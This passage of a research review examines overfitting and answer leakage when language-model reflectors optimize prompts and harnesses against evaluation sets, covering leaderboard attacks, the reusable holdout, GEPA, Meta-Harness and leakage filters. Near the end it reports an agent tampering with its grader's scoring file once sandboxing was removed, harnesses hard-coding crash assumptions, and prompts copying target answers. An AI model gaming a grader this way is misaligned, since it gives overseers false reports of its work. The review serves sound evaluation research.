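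The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Twenty copies of a reflector that share their findings, each with its own running best, would be much like one contestant with 20 accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a new attack on the Ladder and a randomized version with a better error guarantee.

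### The reusable holdout

The Ladder gives no estimate for a submission that fails to improve. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a method that answers every query until a budget runs out. It compares performance on two sets, which correspond here to the feedback set and the selection set:

1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B.
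2. For each new artefact, compute the average score on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than T plus some random noise, return the feedback-set score.
4. Otherwise, return the selection-set score with noise added, and reduce B by one.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

Suppose T is 4 points. A prompt that scores 70% on the feedback set and 69% on the selection set will usually get the reply "70%", which reveals only that the two scores are close. A prompt with copied answers might score 90% and 71%. The reply would then be something like 71.4% and would use one unit of the budget.

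The proof relies on *differential privacy*, a standard under which changing any single item barely alters the probability of any reply. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that users don't need to understand this theory to use the method. With high probability, every answer is close to the true average until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the selection set, as long as only a limited number of them overfit the feedback set. The selection items must be drawn at random, and the reflector must have no other access to them.

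In theory, this suits a reflection loop, because a reflector that reads target values from the feedback set can inflate its score there, and the method detects the resulting gap. But a reflector that copies answers on every turn would soon use up the budget. The proven guarantee also requires far more data than prompt developers have. For 250 queries, a budget of 10, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 60 million items. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the true requirement is probably much lower, but a developer with 300 items can't claim the guarantee.

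### Rounding and submission limits

Rounding is easier to implement, but attackers can often get around it by taking a larger step, which makes each target's effect on the score larger than the rounding error. Suppose the evaluator rounds the total squared error from the first example to the nearest 10, so the baseline of 69 becomes 70. If the reflector adds 100 to each answer in turn, instead of 1, the rounded totals are 9,270, 10,470 and 8,670. The formula for a step of 100 is (S₀ − Sᵢ + 10,000) / 200, which again gives exactly 4, −2 and 7.

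Rounding hides the answers better when the evaluator also limits how extreme the submitted probabilities can be. Whitehill gives an example in which two different labelings of four items have losses of 1.18479 and 1.18488, so a reported loss of 1.185 can't distinguish them. Kaggle restricted probabilities to a fixed range, and he never found a reliable way to probe seven images at once, which slowed his attack but didn't stop it. The random vote also works with coarse rounding, as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or about 3 points for 1,000 items. Kaggle's rounding, to five decimal places, was much finer than that.

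Submission limits restrict leakage more reliably. With 10 random lists instead of 250, the vote gets only about 53% of 1,000 items right. But a daily limit still lets submissions add up. Whitehill's contest allowed five a day, so his 98 rounds needed only 20 days.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest two other defences. The evaluator could randomly change some labels before computing the score, so that an attacker can't be sure of any label it recovers. The evaluator could instead score a random subset of the items. The subset should change between submissions, because Whitehill also derived an attack that works when the subset is unknown but fixed.

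### The evidence from Kaggle

Ordinary contestants seem to overfit much less than these attacks would allow. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part that decides the final ranking. A large drop from public to private scores would be a sign of overfitting.

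In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points and about as likely to be positive as negative. The scores matched closely even in a competition that received more than 35,000 submissions. In the most popular competitions, the differences were about 1 point at most, even among the top 10% of submissions. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had an obvious problem, such as a public set of 90 items or public and private sets that contained different kinds of data. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in normal work and question whether limiting reuse of a test set makes results more reliable.

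This is good evidence that attacks that are possible in theory rarely happen by accident. It transfers poorly to reflecting models, mainly because their evaluation sets are much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as protection, whereas the selection set in DSPy's AIME tutorial has 45. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent-improvement system whose held-out sets mostly contain four to eight cases. On the largest, which has 19, the score rose by 10.5 points, close to the 11.1-point gain on the other 81 cases. The developers cite this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5% of 19 is two cases, which could easily be luck.

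Experienced Kaggle contestants also have a reason to distrust small gains, because if they overfit the public score they will lose on the private one, whereas nothing in a reflection loop penalizes a gain that later disappears. In addition, Kaggle contestants receive only a number, not a message about each failure.

### Models that submit hundreds of times

Automated searches are a closer comparison. In *hyperparameter optimization*, an older example, software tries many settings for a learning algorithm and keeps the best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds harmful overfitting to the validation scores in about 40% of runs.

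Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested research agents built on Claude that wrote and trained machine-learning models for eight datasets. In one condition, the evaluator replied with a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the previous best. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. For 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the researchers could also guarantee with 95% confidence that the true accuracy of every new best model is within 4.7 points of its measured accuracy. The same formula gives a margin of about 13 points for 1,000 items and 250 submissions.

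The agents sometimes overfit heavily when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on untouched data. The limited channel and neutral instructions therefore probably both contributed to the good results in the other conditions.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports longer runs, in which a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation items. Under existing selection methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The paper's own method, REUSE, reduced this to zero, and its final programs performed within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. The false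 acceptances evidently did little harm to the final result in this task, but they would have misled a developer who relied on any one of them.

REUSE reveals to the model only which change was accepted, if any. A change is accepted if, on the items where the old and new versions disagree, the new version wins too often for chance to explain. The test becomes stricter as the run continues, because the number of possible histories grows. With eight candidates per round, an overall error rate of 5% and half of each test's error allowance reserved for estimating the size of the gain, a candidate in the first round could pass with 11 wins and no losses. In round 100, after five accepted changes, a candidate would need 69 wins and no losses, which is impossible with a selection set of 45 items.

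### What the theory leaves out

All these guarantees depend on limiting how much information the evaluator sends. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) explicitly adds up the bits in every reply. By this count, a rule that only keeps or drops each candidate leaks at most T bits in T rounds. The method works for verdicts and rounded scores because the number of possible replies is fixed in advance.

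Free text has no such limit unless somebody imposes one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, and an AIME answer needs about 10. A 27-token message could therefore encode the answers to all 45 selection problems in the DSPy tutorial, so a length limit provides little protection on its own. The general bound in Bertran and colleagues allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token message and 5,000 items. They describe the bound as loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

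The theory gives a worst-case limit on the damage from a message of a given length, but counting bits can't show whether a particular message leaks a target value. An explanation, such as the advice to average the two parallel sides, could carry more bits than "242", but only the number gives the answer away.

A language model's prior knowledge also affects how much an evaluator's feedback reveals. A model that has already narrowed an AIME problem down to 242 or 317 learns that the answer is 242 when the evaluator rejects 317. Prior knowledge also makes short hints more useful for legitimate work. In one of Bertran and colleagues' experiments, a 16-token summary let a fresh agent reproduce a language-model training recipe with about 30 unusual choices, because the agent already knew what the summary's abbreviations meant.

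The most serious problem arises when the model saw the selection items during its original training. The guarantee for REUSE requires the evaluation set to be independent of the starting system and everything else that shapes the search, and the other proofs need similar independence. A public benchmark may fail this condition before the first submission. Limiting the evaluator to one bit per turn can't restore independence, because the model may already know some of the answers.

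## Experiments on what richer feedback gains

One bit of feedback per attempt on whether the answer is correct can substantially improve a language model's accuracy, as an early dispute about self-correction showed. By 2023, several papers had reported that models improve their answers by criticizing and revising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this procedure raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change an answer, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds.

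### Why one bit matters

The stop signal keeps a model from revising answers that are already correct. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 problems right, and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. If it revises everything, it gains 5 answers and loses 7.5, ending with 72.5 on average. If the evaluator stops it whenever an answer is correct, it keeps the 75 and gains 5, for a total of 80, even though it is no better at revising.

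The signal also raises the score of blind guessing. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, but a guesser who never repeats an answer and stops when the evaluator accepts one will always be right within five attempts. These gains would disappear in ordinary use, where no such evaluator is available for new questions. A reflection loop can legitimately use the same signal on the feedback set, because the final score comes from other items.

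Later work mostly supports the view that models need outside help to find their mistakes, and less help to fix them. Tyen and colleagues (2023) reported this result in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. Giving the location diagnoses the error without stating the answer. Kamoi and colleagues (2024), in the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available. Training can replace some of that feedback. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, taught models to improve their own answers without a verdict at test time, though the training used verdicts. The 2023 result therefore applies to the models of that time and isn't a permanent limit.

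### Text against scores

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA on the theory that a model learns more from reading about an attempt than from its score. They mainly compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model's weights using only scores. Across six benchmarks, GEPA improved the small model Qwen3 8B by 9.6 points on average, with at most about 7,000 attempts per benchmark. GRPO improved it by 3.7 points with 24,000 attempts, although it beat GEPA on AIME problems (38% against 32%). They also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, which uses overall scores to search for good combinations of instructions and worked examples. GPT-4.1 Mini improved by 12.2 points with GEPA and by 5.6 with MIPROv2.

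These differences are large, but the methods differ in much more than their feedback (GRPO changes weights, for example, while GEPA changes prompts). Two other results in the same paper suggest that text feedback doesn't explain all of GEPA's gain. TextGrad, which received nearly the same feedback as GEPA, gained 6.1 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, barely more than MIPROv2. When Agrawal and colleagues kept GEPA's feedback but always built on the prompt with the best average, the gain on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. About half of GEPA's gain in that test therefore depended on how it chose which prompts to build on.

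*optimize_anything* comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback, because it runs the same optimizer with and without side information. One test optimized a prompt for the Facility Support Analysis dataset. The reflector received an overall score, alone or with a score for each aspect of the output. With the extra scores, the loop reached 0.80 on the selection set within 100 attempts, whereas the version with one score needed about 600. The final test scores were 86.3 with the extra scores and 82.5 without them. The extra feedback contained no text, so this is evidence for more detailed scoring, not for written explanations.

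In the tests on programs, the side information did include text. For 31 operations on a graphics chip, it contained compiler errors and extracts from the manual. When the optimizer worked on each operation separately, ten of the 31 programs (32.3%) ran at least 10% faster than the standard version, compared with four (12.9%) with scores alone.

The count of fast programs is a better guide than the average speedup, which was 4.11 times with side information and 1.15 times without it. If the 4.11 average covers all 31 operations, the ten fast programs must average more than ten times the standard speed, so a few extreme cases probably account for most of it. When the optimizer worked on several operations together, 40% of the programs passed the 10% mark with side information and none did without it.

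On circle packing, the version with scores alone reached 94% of the best result. The side information showed which part of the program to change, which a total score couldn't do. For example, if the positions looked reasonable but many circles had shrunk to almost nothing, the reflector could switch to a better method for choosing the radii.

None of these three tests measures how much an answer key helps the reflector on a task that must generalize. In the same paper's AIME experiment, the reflector saw the correct answers, and GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 46.7% to 60.0%. The ablation leaves out AIME, so the 13-point gain could come from the answers, the model's reasoning, or the search itself.

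### Scores, summaries and full traces

Lee and colleagues varied what the Meta-Harness proposer could read while it wrote text-classification harnesses. On the three datasets, a model must predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The proposer could always read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. In one condition it received nothing else, in another it also received summaries written by a language model, and in the third it also received full traces. The last row below comes from a separate comparison on the same task, in which the proposer wrote every harness independently from the same starting point.

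| What the proposer learned from earlier harnesses | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses better than a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 34.0% | 44.2% | Not given |

The median harness written with traces beat the best one written without them. The last row shows that a proposer that learned nothing from earlier attempts did about as well as one that read all their scores, and its best harness was better. On this task, the scores seem to have been nearly useless for writing the next harness, though they still determined which one to keep.

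All these figures are accuracies on the search set, and the proposer reads traces from that set that contain the correct labels. Some of the 15-point advantage could therefore come from copied answers or from lessons that apply only to those items. Copying can't explain all of it, because the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on test items, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed alternative, and also led on average across nine datasets not used in the search. But the ablation doesn't include test scores for the harnesses written from scores or summaries, so we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain on new items.

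Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) report a very similar ablation in *MoMHa*, a system that searches for harnesses that are accurate, safe and cheap. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 57.0% with full traces. These results are doubtful as independent evidence, because two of the three numbers are within 0.3 points of the best accuracies from Lee and colleagues, and the third is identical to their median for summaries. The numbers also don't fit a single run on the 50-item search set, which should give a multiple of 2%. Averaging over several runs or models could explain them, but no averaging is reported for this test. It is safer to count the two ablations as one result.

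### Why summaries might not help

Both papers suggest that summaries leave out what the proposer needs. Lee and colleagues say that compression may remove useful diagnostic details, and Mukherjee and Tanjim add that a summary can hide which call went wrong when a harness makes several model calls. For the trapezoid problem, a summary such as "the model made errors in geometry" would be accurate but no more useful than a score of zero, because it would leave out the faulty subtraction.

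A summary can also be wrong, because the model that writes it has to guess the cause of a failure before anyone has tested a fix. The proposer may then spend several turns repairing something that was never broken. Scores can't mislead in this way because they don't suggest a cause. Neither ablation tests this explanation, but an experiment could do so by having people write accurate summaries of the same length, or by letting the proposer check each summary against its trace.

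The evidence that summaries do harm is weak, however. In Lee and colleagues' ablation, the median was 0.3 points higher with summaries than without. Only the best harness was worse with summaries, and the best of 40 attempts depends heavily on luck. Independent attempts with no feedback produced a better best harness than either condition. The results support the weaker claim that these summaries didn't help. They also don't rule out that summaries designed for the task, such as a list of failed requirements, could help.

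### A case where traces added little

Full traces don't always improve accuracy. In a larger experiment, Mukherjee and Tanjim replaced the traces and separate scores with one combined reward and tested the resulting harnesses on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and database queries. Mean accuracy was 53.9% in both conditions. On three safety tasks, where a harness must refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, the safety score was 78.1% with traces and 75.4% without. A single reward can't show whether a revision has made the model too permissive or too cautious, which may explain why traces helped on these tasks.

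In both conditions, the proposer also read a file of advice for each kind of task, listing common mistakes and strategies to try. Mukherjee and Tanjim wrote these files partly so that the proposer wouldn't have to rediscover these from traces. That may explain the tie, since feedback adds less when the advice already covers what usually goes wrong.

Richer feedback can also reduce the total number of tokens a system uses. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) describes a system that rewrites programs for graphics chips, and tests it with several kinds of information removed. In one version, the model received only each program's correctness and total running time, without timings for individual workloads or output from the profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. Over five trials, the complete system used an average of 7 million tokens, fewer than any reduced version, even though its individual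 reports were longer.

### Nine ways to choose the evidence

*What Should the Reflector See?*, by Zhou and Cheng, is the most detailed comparison of what a reflector should read. They used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as both task model and reflector. In each of 20 turns, the task model answered 20 items from the feedback set, and the reflector wrote five revisions of the prompt, each usually based on three of those items. Zhou and Cheng evaluated every final prompt three times on the test set. The five datasets cover competition mathematics (LiveBench-Math and OlympiadBench), graduate-level science (GPQA), questions that need facts from several articles (HotpotQA) and following precise instructions (IFBench).

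The gains below are average percentage points over the starting prompt. The last column leaves out LiveBench-Math and averages the other four datasets.

| Strategy | What the reflector reads or writes | Selection gain | Test gain | Test gain on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures-only | Only items the task model got wrong | 7.9 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced-mix | Failures and successes, two of one and one of the other | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
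| Alternating | No items on odd turns, random items on even turns | 9.2 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| With-knowledge | Random items; must write down facts and formulas | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| No-examples+Val | No items; the loop tests revisions on three items each | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No-knowledge | Random items; may write down only methods and formats | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Natural-mix | Random items | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
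| LLM-judge | Random items; a model picks the most promising revision | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| No-examples | No items; the first revision skips the three-item test | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Failures-only has the largest average gain, but nearly all of it comes from a 33.7-point gain on one dataset. On the other four, it did worse than a reflector that read no items and relied on testing. The differences in the last column are small, though. In several runs no revision beat the starting prompt, so the "gain" was only the difference between two evaluations of the same prompt, which was as large as 1.3 points in either direction.

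The comparison between Natural-mix and No-examples+Val is the most relevant to the value of feedback. Both test five revisions on three items each and keep the best, but only Natural-mix shows the reflector any attempts. Natural-mix did better on three datasets and worse on two, and its average was 0.8 points lower. Testing revisions mattered more than showing the reflector attempts, since adding the three-item test to No-examples raised the average by 3.1 points. Scores improved on all five datasets, although the gain on HotpotQA was only noise. Even without examples, the reflector read a description of the task, including the types of answer expected, and used its general knowledge of how models fail.

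In LLM-judge, a model reads the revisions and the evidence, then predicts which revision will score best on new items. Choosing by measured scores instead gained another 1.5 points on average, and the judge never improved on the starting prompt in three of the five datasets. Using the judge did require fewer evaluations, because the loop tested only the revision the judge chose.

### What the best prompts had learned

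The 33.7-point gain on LiveBench-Math probably has little to do with mathematics. Some of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions tell the model to write the chosen letter five times, as in "EEEEE", but the grader in this experiment accepted only "E". The winning Failures-only prompt tells the task model to ignore that instruction and put exactly one letter in the final box. The Balanced-mix prompt, which gained 28.2 points, also has the model box a single letter, while several weaker prompts tell it to repeat the letter as asked. The Failures-only prompt also warns against running out of space before answering, which counted as a failure. Zhou and Cheng caution that these results don't establish better reasoning.

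Only feedback could teach this, because the question and the grader contradicted each other. The lesson also carried over to the test set, which used the same grader. A held-out test set can reveal copied answers, but not a prompt fitted to the grader's quirks. Such a prompt is useful if the same software will read the answers in practice, but its score is misleading if it is supposed to measure mathematical ability.

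Formatting also played a large part in a GEPA run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, two prompt revisions raised accuracy on the selection set from 85.9% to 91.9%. The first told the model to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals. The second added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about the subject. The paper notes that a single run can't show how reliably GEPA would find such a prompt again.

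On HotpotQA, the task model saw only three paragraphs per question, and these often lacked a necessary fact. The useful lesson here was to have the model fill such gaps from its own knowledge. Three strategies improved on the starting prompt, by 2.7 to 7.8 points, and all three of their prompts include this instruction.

One of these was With-knowledge, whose prompt also names Mick Jackson as the director of a film about Morrie Schwartz. That answer almost certainly comes from a feedback item and would be useless on other questions. The prompt still gained 6.0 points on the test set, presumably because of the general rule beside it. A prompt that contains a copied answer may therefore also contain something useful.

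Zhou and Cheng told their No-knowledge reflector not to copy facts or answers, and it produced no improvement on HotpotQA. But its instructions would have allowed the general rule, so the failure may be due to chance in a single run. Across all five datasets, encouraging subject knowledge instead of forbidding it gained an average of 0.9 points and helped on only two.

### Gains that don't last

Zhou and Cheng's selection scores predicted test scores only roughly, with a correlation of 0.70 across the 45 runs. The gap between the gains in selection score and test score was widest on IFBench, at 7.7 points. Luck and a harder test set are better explanations for this gap than leaked answers. The two strategies that never showed the reflector an item gave it no answers to copy, yet they had some of the widest gaps on IFBench, at 10.0 and 9.5 points.

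Local improvements were an even worse guide. No-examples ranked first for how often its revisions beat their parents on the selection set, but last for final accuracy. Beating a parent is easy if the parent is weak. *AdaGEPA* (2026) identifies a related problem in GEPA, where improvement on the chosen feedback items doesn't reliably raise the best score on the full selection set. It changes how GEPA chooses these items, using the structure of the task and earlier results, and achieved higher average selection scores than its competitors across six benchmarks with the same number of attempts. So the choice of items can matter even when the form of the feedback stays the same.

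Zhou and Cheng ran each strategy only once per dataset. Evaluating the final prompt three times reduces noise in the score, but it doesn't show whether a second search would find an equally good prompt. The strategies also used the same number of turns but not the same number of model calls. And because the study used only one small model, a stronger reflector might make better use of the same evidence. The study gives good reason to doubt that one kind of evidence is best everywhere, but it's too small to rank the nine strategies.

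### Longer feedback, new knowledge or the answer itself

Richer feedback is almost always longer, so it gives the reflector more to read and may lead it to reason for longer. Length alone doesn't seem to be enough, since adding summaries in Lee and colleagues' ablation made the feedback longer but didn't help. A stricter control would give the reflector an equally long trace from a different attempt. If that helped as much as the matching trace, the benefit couldn't come from diagnosis. None of the comparisons above includes this control.

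Feedback can also supply knowledge that the model never had. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment with AMD chips, GPT-4o already received compiler errors and speed measurements without GEPA. Letting it also consult technical manuals raised use of the chips' vector units from 4.25% to 16.33%. GEPA's evaluator fetched relevant manual passages in response to errors, and a single prompt from GEPA's search reached 26.85% without any lookup. Much of the gain may have come from the manuals. That is a good reason to include them, but it isn't evidence that a better explanation of the failure would have had the same effect.

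The most important confusion is between explaining a failure and revealing the answer. For the trapezoid problem, an evaluator could send any of four messages:

| | Without the target value | With the target value |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a diagnosis** | "Incorrect." | "Incorrect. The answer is 242." |
| **With a diagnosis** | "You subtracted from the longer side. Average the parallel sides first." | The same advice, then "The answer is 242." |

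An experiment with all four conditions would show what the evidence and the answer key each add, but most studies change both at once. The traces in Meta-Harness contain the model's working and the correct labels. In Zhou and Cheng's study, the remark about "EEEEE" and "E" suggests that the feedback included correct answers, so a reflector that read examples got both the evidence and the key. The No-knowledge condition restricts what the reflector may write, but the reflector still reads everything. The circle-packing tests in *optimize_anything* avoid the problem because circle packing has no answer key, but a packing program doesn't have to work on new items.

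*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers three of the four messages, although its purpose is to train a model's weights. The researchers asked a model to revise its solutions to mathematics problems it kept getting wrong, after giving it one of three critiques: a verdict, a verdict with the correct answer, or a step-by-step review. The step-by-step reviews led to many more correct revisions than either short message, including the one that gave the answer. This suggests that knowing where a solution went wrong can help a model more than knowing the correct answer. But GPT-4o wrote the reviews, which were also much longer, and a careful review of a mathematics solution can easily include the correct answer.

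## Experiments in which the reflector sees the answers

Much of what reflectors write after reading target values falls between a copied answer and a learned skill. A reflector may list the corrected values as exceptions, treat every future problem as similar to the ones it has read about, or avoid an answer that is seldom right. These habits are harder to recognize as leaks than a copied number, and some raise the score even on a held-out test set.

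### Copied values

Richter and colleagues print a GEPA prompt that contains expected outputs from failed tests. The tasks were short Python problems whose descriptions lacked important details, so the task model often had to guess what the tests required. For a function that calculates the surface area of a cylinder's ends, the prompt reports that an input of 5 must return about 78.5375. For a conversion from degrees to radians, it gives the expected result for 120 as about 6,875 and advises the task model to work backwards to whatever constant produces it. (120 degrees is about 2.09 radians, so the test seems to have the conversion the wrong way round.)

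The reflector also gave the wrong formula for one of the answers it copied. The prompt describes 78.5375 as 2πr², the combined area of the top and bottom, but for a radius of 5 that is about 157. The expected value is 3.1415 × 5², the area of one end, so a program that followed the prompt's formula would fail the test that the number came from. On new problems, GEPA raised the pass rate only from 33.9% to 34.1%.

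### A filter for leaked answers

Richter and colleagues' method, AGOPS, uses GEPA to improve a guideline that advises users on what to mention in their prompts. During the search, a language model called the prompt writer plays the user. It reads the guideline, an incomplete question and the reference answer, and writes a complete prompt. The task model receives only this prompt. The reference answer stands in for things a real user would know but forget to mention, such as whether a function must keep a list in its original order.

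This arrangement rewards leaking, because the task model does best when the prompt contains the answer. Without a constraint, the prompts grew more similar to the reference answers during optimization, even though the prompt writer had instructions not to copy them. Under one guideline from such a run, the writer had to give details of the reference program down to its loop bounds, comparison operators and starting values. A task model given such a prompt is closer to transcribing a program than writing one. Richter and colleagues never saw a guideline with an open instruction to copy the answer, but the search favoured guidelines under which the writer happened to leak it.

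Their constraint cuts the question, the answer and the prompt into overlapping sequences of six characters and ignores every sequence that already appears in the question. The leakage score λ is the share of the answer's remaining sequences that also appear in the prompt:

λ = |(prompt ∩ answer) \ question| / |answer \ question|

Suppose an answer contains 200 different sequences, and 50 of them are already in the question. If the prompt reproduces 60 of the other 150, λ is 0.4. To set a threshold for each dataset, the researchers measured λ for complete, well-written prompts, which share some wording with the answer for innocent reasons. They used the 99th percentile of those scores, so the threshold rejects almost no legitimate prompts. It ranged from 0.25 for programming to 0.45 for school mathematics, so a prompt with a λ of 0.4 would fail for programming but pass for school mathematics.

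The prompt writer gets eight attempts to stay below the threshold. If all eight fail, the task model receives the original incomplete question and will probably get it wrong. A guideline that causes blatant copying therefore scores low, and GEPA is unlikely to keep it.

The constraint reduced verbatim copying. It also made the answers harder to recover indirectly, which Richter and colleagues tested by asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reconstruct each reference answer from the prompt. The model recovered less from the constrained prompts than from the original complete questions on the three question-answering datasets, but more on the programming dataset. The researchers attribute this exception to details missing even from the benchmark's full descriptions. For example, one reference program returns `None` for an empty string, and a prompt can't specify that without giving away part of the answer.

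On medical questions, the overlap measure alone rejected 6.7% of prompts written before optimization. Adding the search for phrases that announce an answer raised this to 18.0%, so the overlap measure missed most of the leaks that the two checks caught. Neither check detects a paraphrased answer or a prompt that narrows the possibilities to one plausible answer.

The constrained guidelines contain signs of such leaks. The programming guideline includes an instruction to describe "the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer" and summaries of three particular solutions. The medical guideline includes advice to add supporting details from the answer, and one of its examples is the association between a kidney disease and a type of aneurysm. That association is medical knowledge that the question tests, unlike symptoms, which a patient can report. Richter and colleagues inspected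 the guidelines by hand and found no evidence that the guidelines leak reference answers, but that conclusion seems too generous given these examples.

### Lists where a rule was needed

A correction to one item can also be an example of a general rule. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that shows whether an agent learns the rule or only records the correction.

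In one task, the agent writes a program that counts flight segments for each department of a company. Segments in "review queue B8" don't count, and the only example given is Lufthansa. After a failed practice attempt, the feedback reveals that Thai Airways also belongs to B8 and that ITA Airways doesn't. The hidden category is the founding airlines of Star Alliance. An agent can pass the practice task by writing down the names it has seen, but the test includes other founders, such as United Airlines, along with similar airlines that don't belong. The benchmark has 80 such hidden rules, in areas from medicines to shipping. The researchers checked that the weaker of their two main models, GPT-6-Luna, could identify the members of each group but didn't guess the group from the label and example alone.

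The experiments compared several ways of storing lessons. ACE maintains an itemized playbook, and Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a set of notes after each attempt. The "raw history" condition shows the task model all its earlier programs and the feedback on them.

| What the task model receives | Luna: unseen members recognized | Luna: non-members left alone | Sol: unseen members recognized | Sol: non-members left alone |
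|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1% | 94% | 6% | 39% |
| Raw history | 20% | 82% | 68% | 83% |
| ACE playbook | 12% | 92% | 68% | 95% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet notes | 12% | 95% | 76% | 90% |
| GEPA prompt | 6% | 96% | 48% | 66% |

With Luna, the methods mostly produced lists. ACE passed 95% of the practice levels but solved only 8% of the test inputs that contained unseen members. Its playbook for the airline task included the names Lufthansa and Thai Airways and advice to go by the exact airline name. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet solved 59% and 60% of those inputs from the same kind of feedback. So whether a reflector turns answers into a list or a rule depends partly on how capable it is. GEPA benefited less from the stronger model, because its prompts also led programs to exclude many airlines and other values that didn't belong.

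Luna had the necessary knowledge but failed to infer that the corrections had something in common. When Qiu and colleagues gave it the hint that each label stands for a well-known named group, without naming any group, ACE's average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 71.5%.

A list is arguably a sensible response to so little evidence. The researchers therefore ran a version in which another member appeared from the second practice attempt onwards, so that a list of the names already revealed would fail again. ACE added the new name in most cases, but it recognized the member it had never seen only 9.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% in the standard version. With the raw history, recognition rose from 19.5% in the standard version to 42.0% in the new one. Luna could evidently learn that a list had failed when it saw the whole record, but not when a method condensed the record into notes. The researchers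 ran each condition only once per series of tasks, so the small differences between methods mean little.

The practice task asks for the largest total, while the test asks for the sum of all the totals. Without a warning that later tasks might ask for a different output, GEPA also copied the practice version into its prompt, and 137 of 160 test programs returned the wrong quantity. Average accuracy from feedback alone was 6.8%. It rose to 49.5% when Qiu and colleagues added the warning, barely above the 47.8% of an agent that never learns.

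### Perfect scores and hard-coded crash types

Some reflectors write assumptions about the scored items into a program. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues observed this in *Harmony Harness* (2026) while improving harnesses for secure programming. On SecRepoBench, a model fills in missing code in a real C or C++ project. Its code must pass the project's tests and withstand an attack on a known flaw. The search used the same 30 tasks for feedback and selection. The researchers held back 60 other tasks, 30 with familiar types of crash and 30 with unfamiliar types.

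In one run, the reflector read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new harness that didn't lower the score for working code. The winning harness scored 100% on the search tasks for code that was both working and secure, up from 46.7% for the original harness. But when the researchers inspected the winning harness's traces, they found that the code was not secure.

The harness could not have edited the grading files, because the evaluations ran in an isolated container and the software restored those files after every edit. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because it relied on scores from the same tasks that the reflector was trying to improve. This diagnosis seems incomplete, because the run also changed what the reflector could read, and we can't tell which change mattered. The raw errors are a plausible cause, since the acceptance rule checked only whether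 the code worked and did not select for security. Yu and colleagues also don't explain how insecure code blocked every exploit, or give this harness's scores on the held-out tasks.

They describe two other failures that are easy to confuse with this one. The first is hard-coding, which they found repeatedly when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), an earlier system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. One DGM harness assumed that every flaw was an out-of-bounds read in a program's text-decoding code. Another applied a fixed series of repairs for out-of-bounds writes. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks to survive selection.

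The second failure was tampering with the grader, which Yu and colleagues provoked deliberately. When they removed the container and the file restoration, the agent immediately tampered with the file that calculates the score, and the run then reported 100% on everything. Protecting the files prevents this but not hard-coding, because a harness can contain false assumptions about crashes without changing the grader.

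The held-out tasks show how much of each method's security gain generalized. The figures below are percentage-point changes from the original harness, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Gain on the search tasks | Gain on new tasks, familiar crash types | Gain on new tasks, unfamiliar crash types | Share kept on unfamiliar types |
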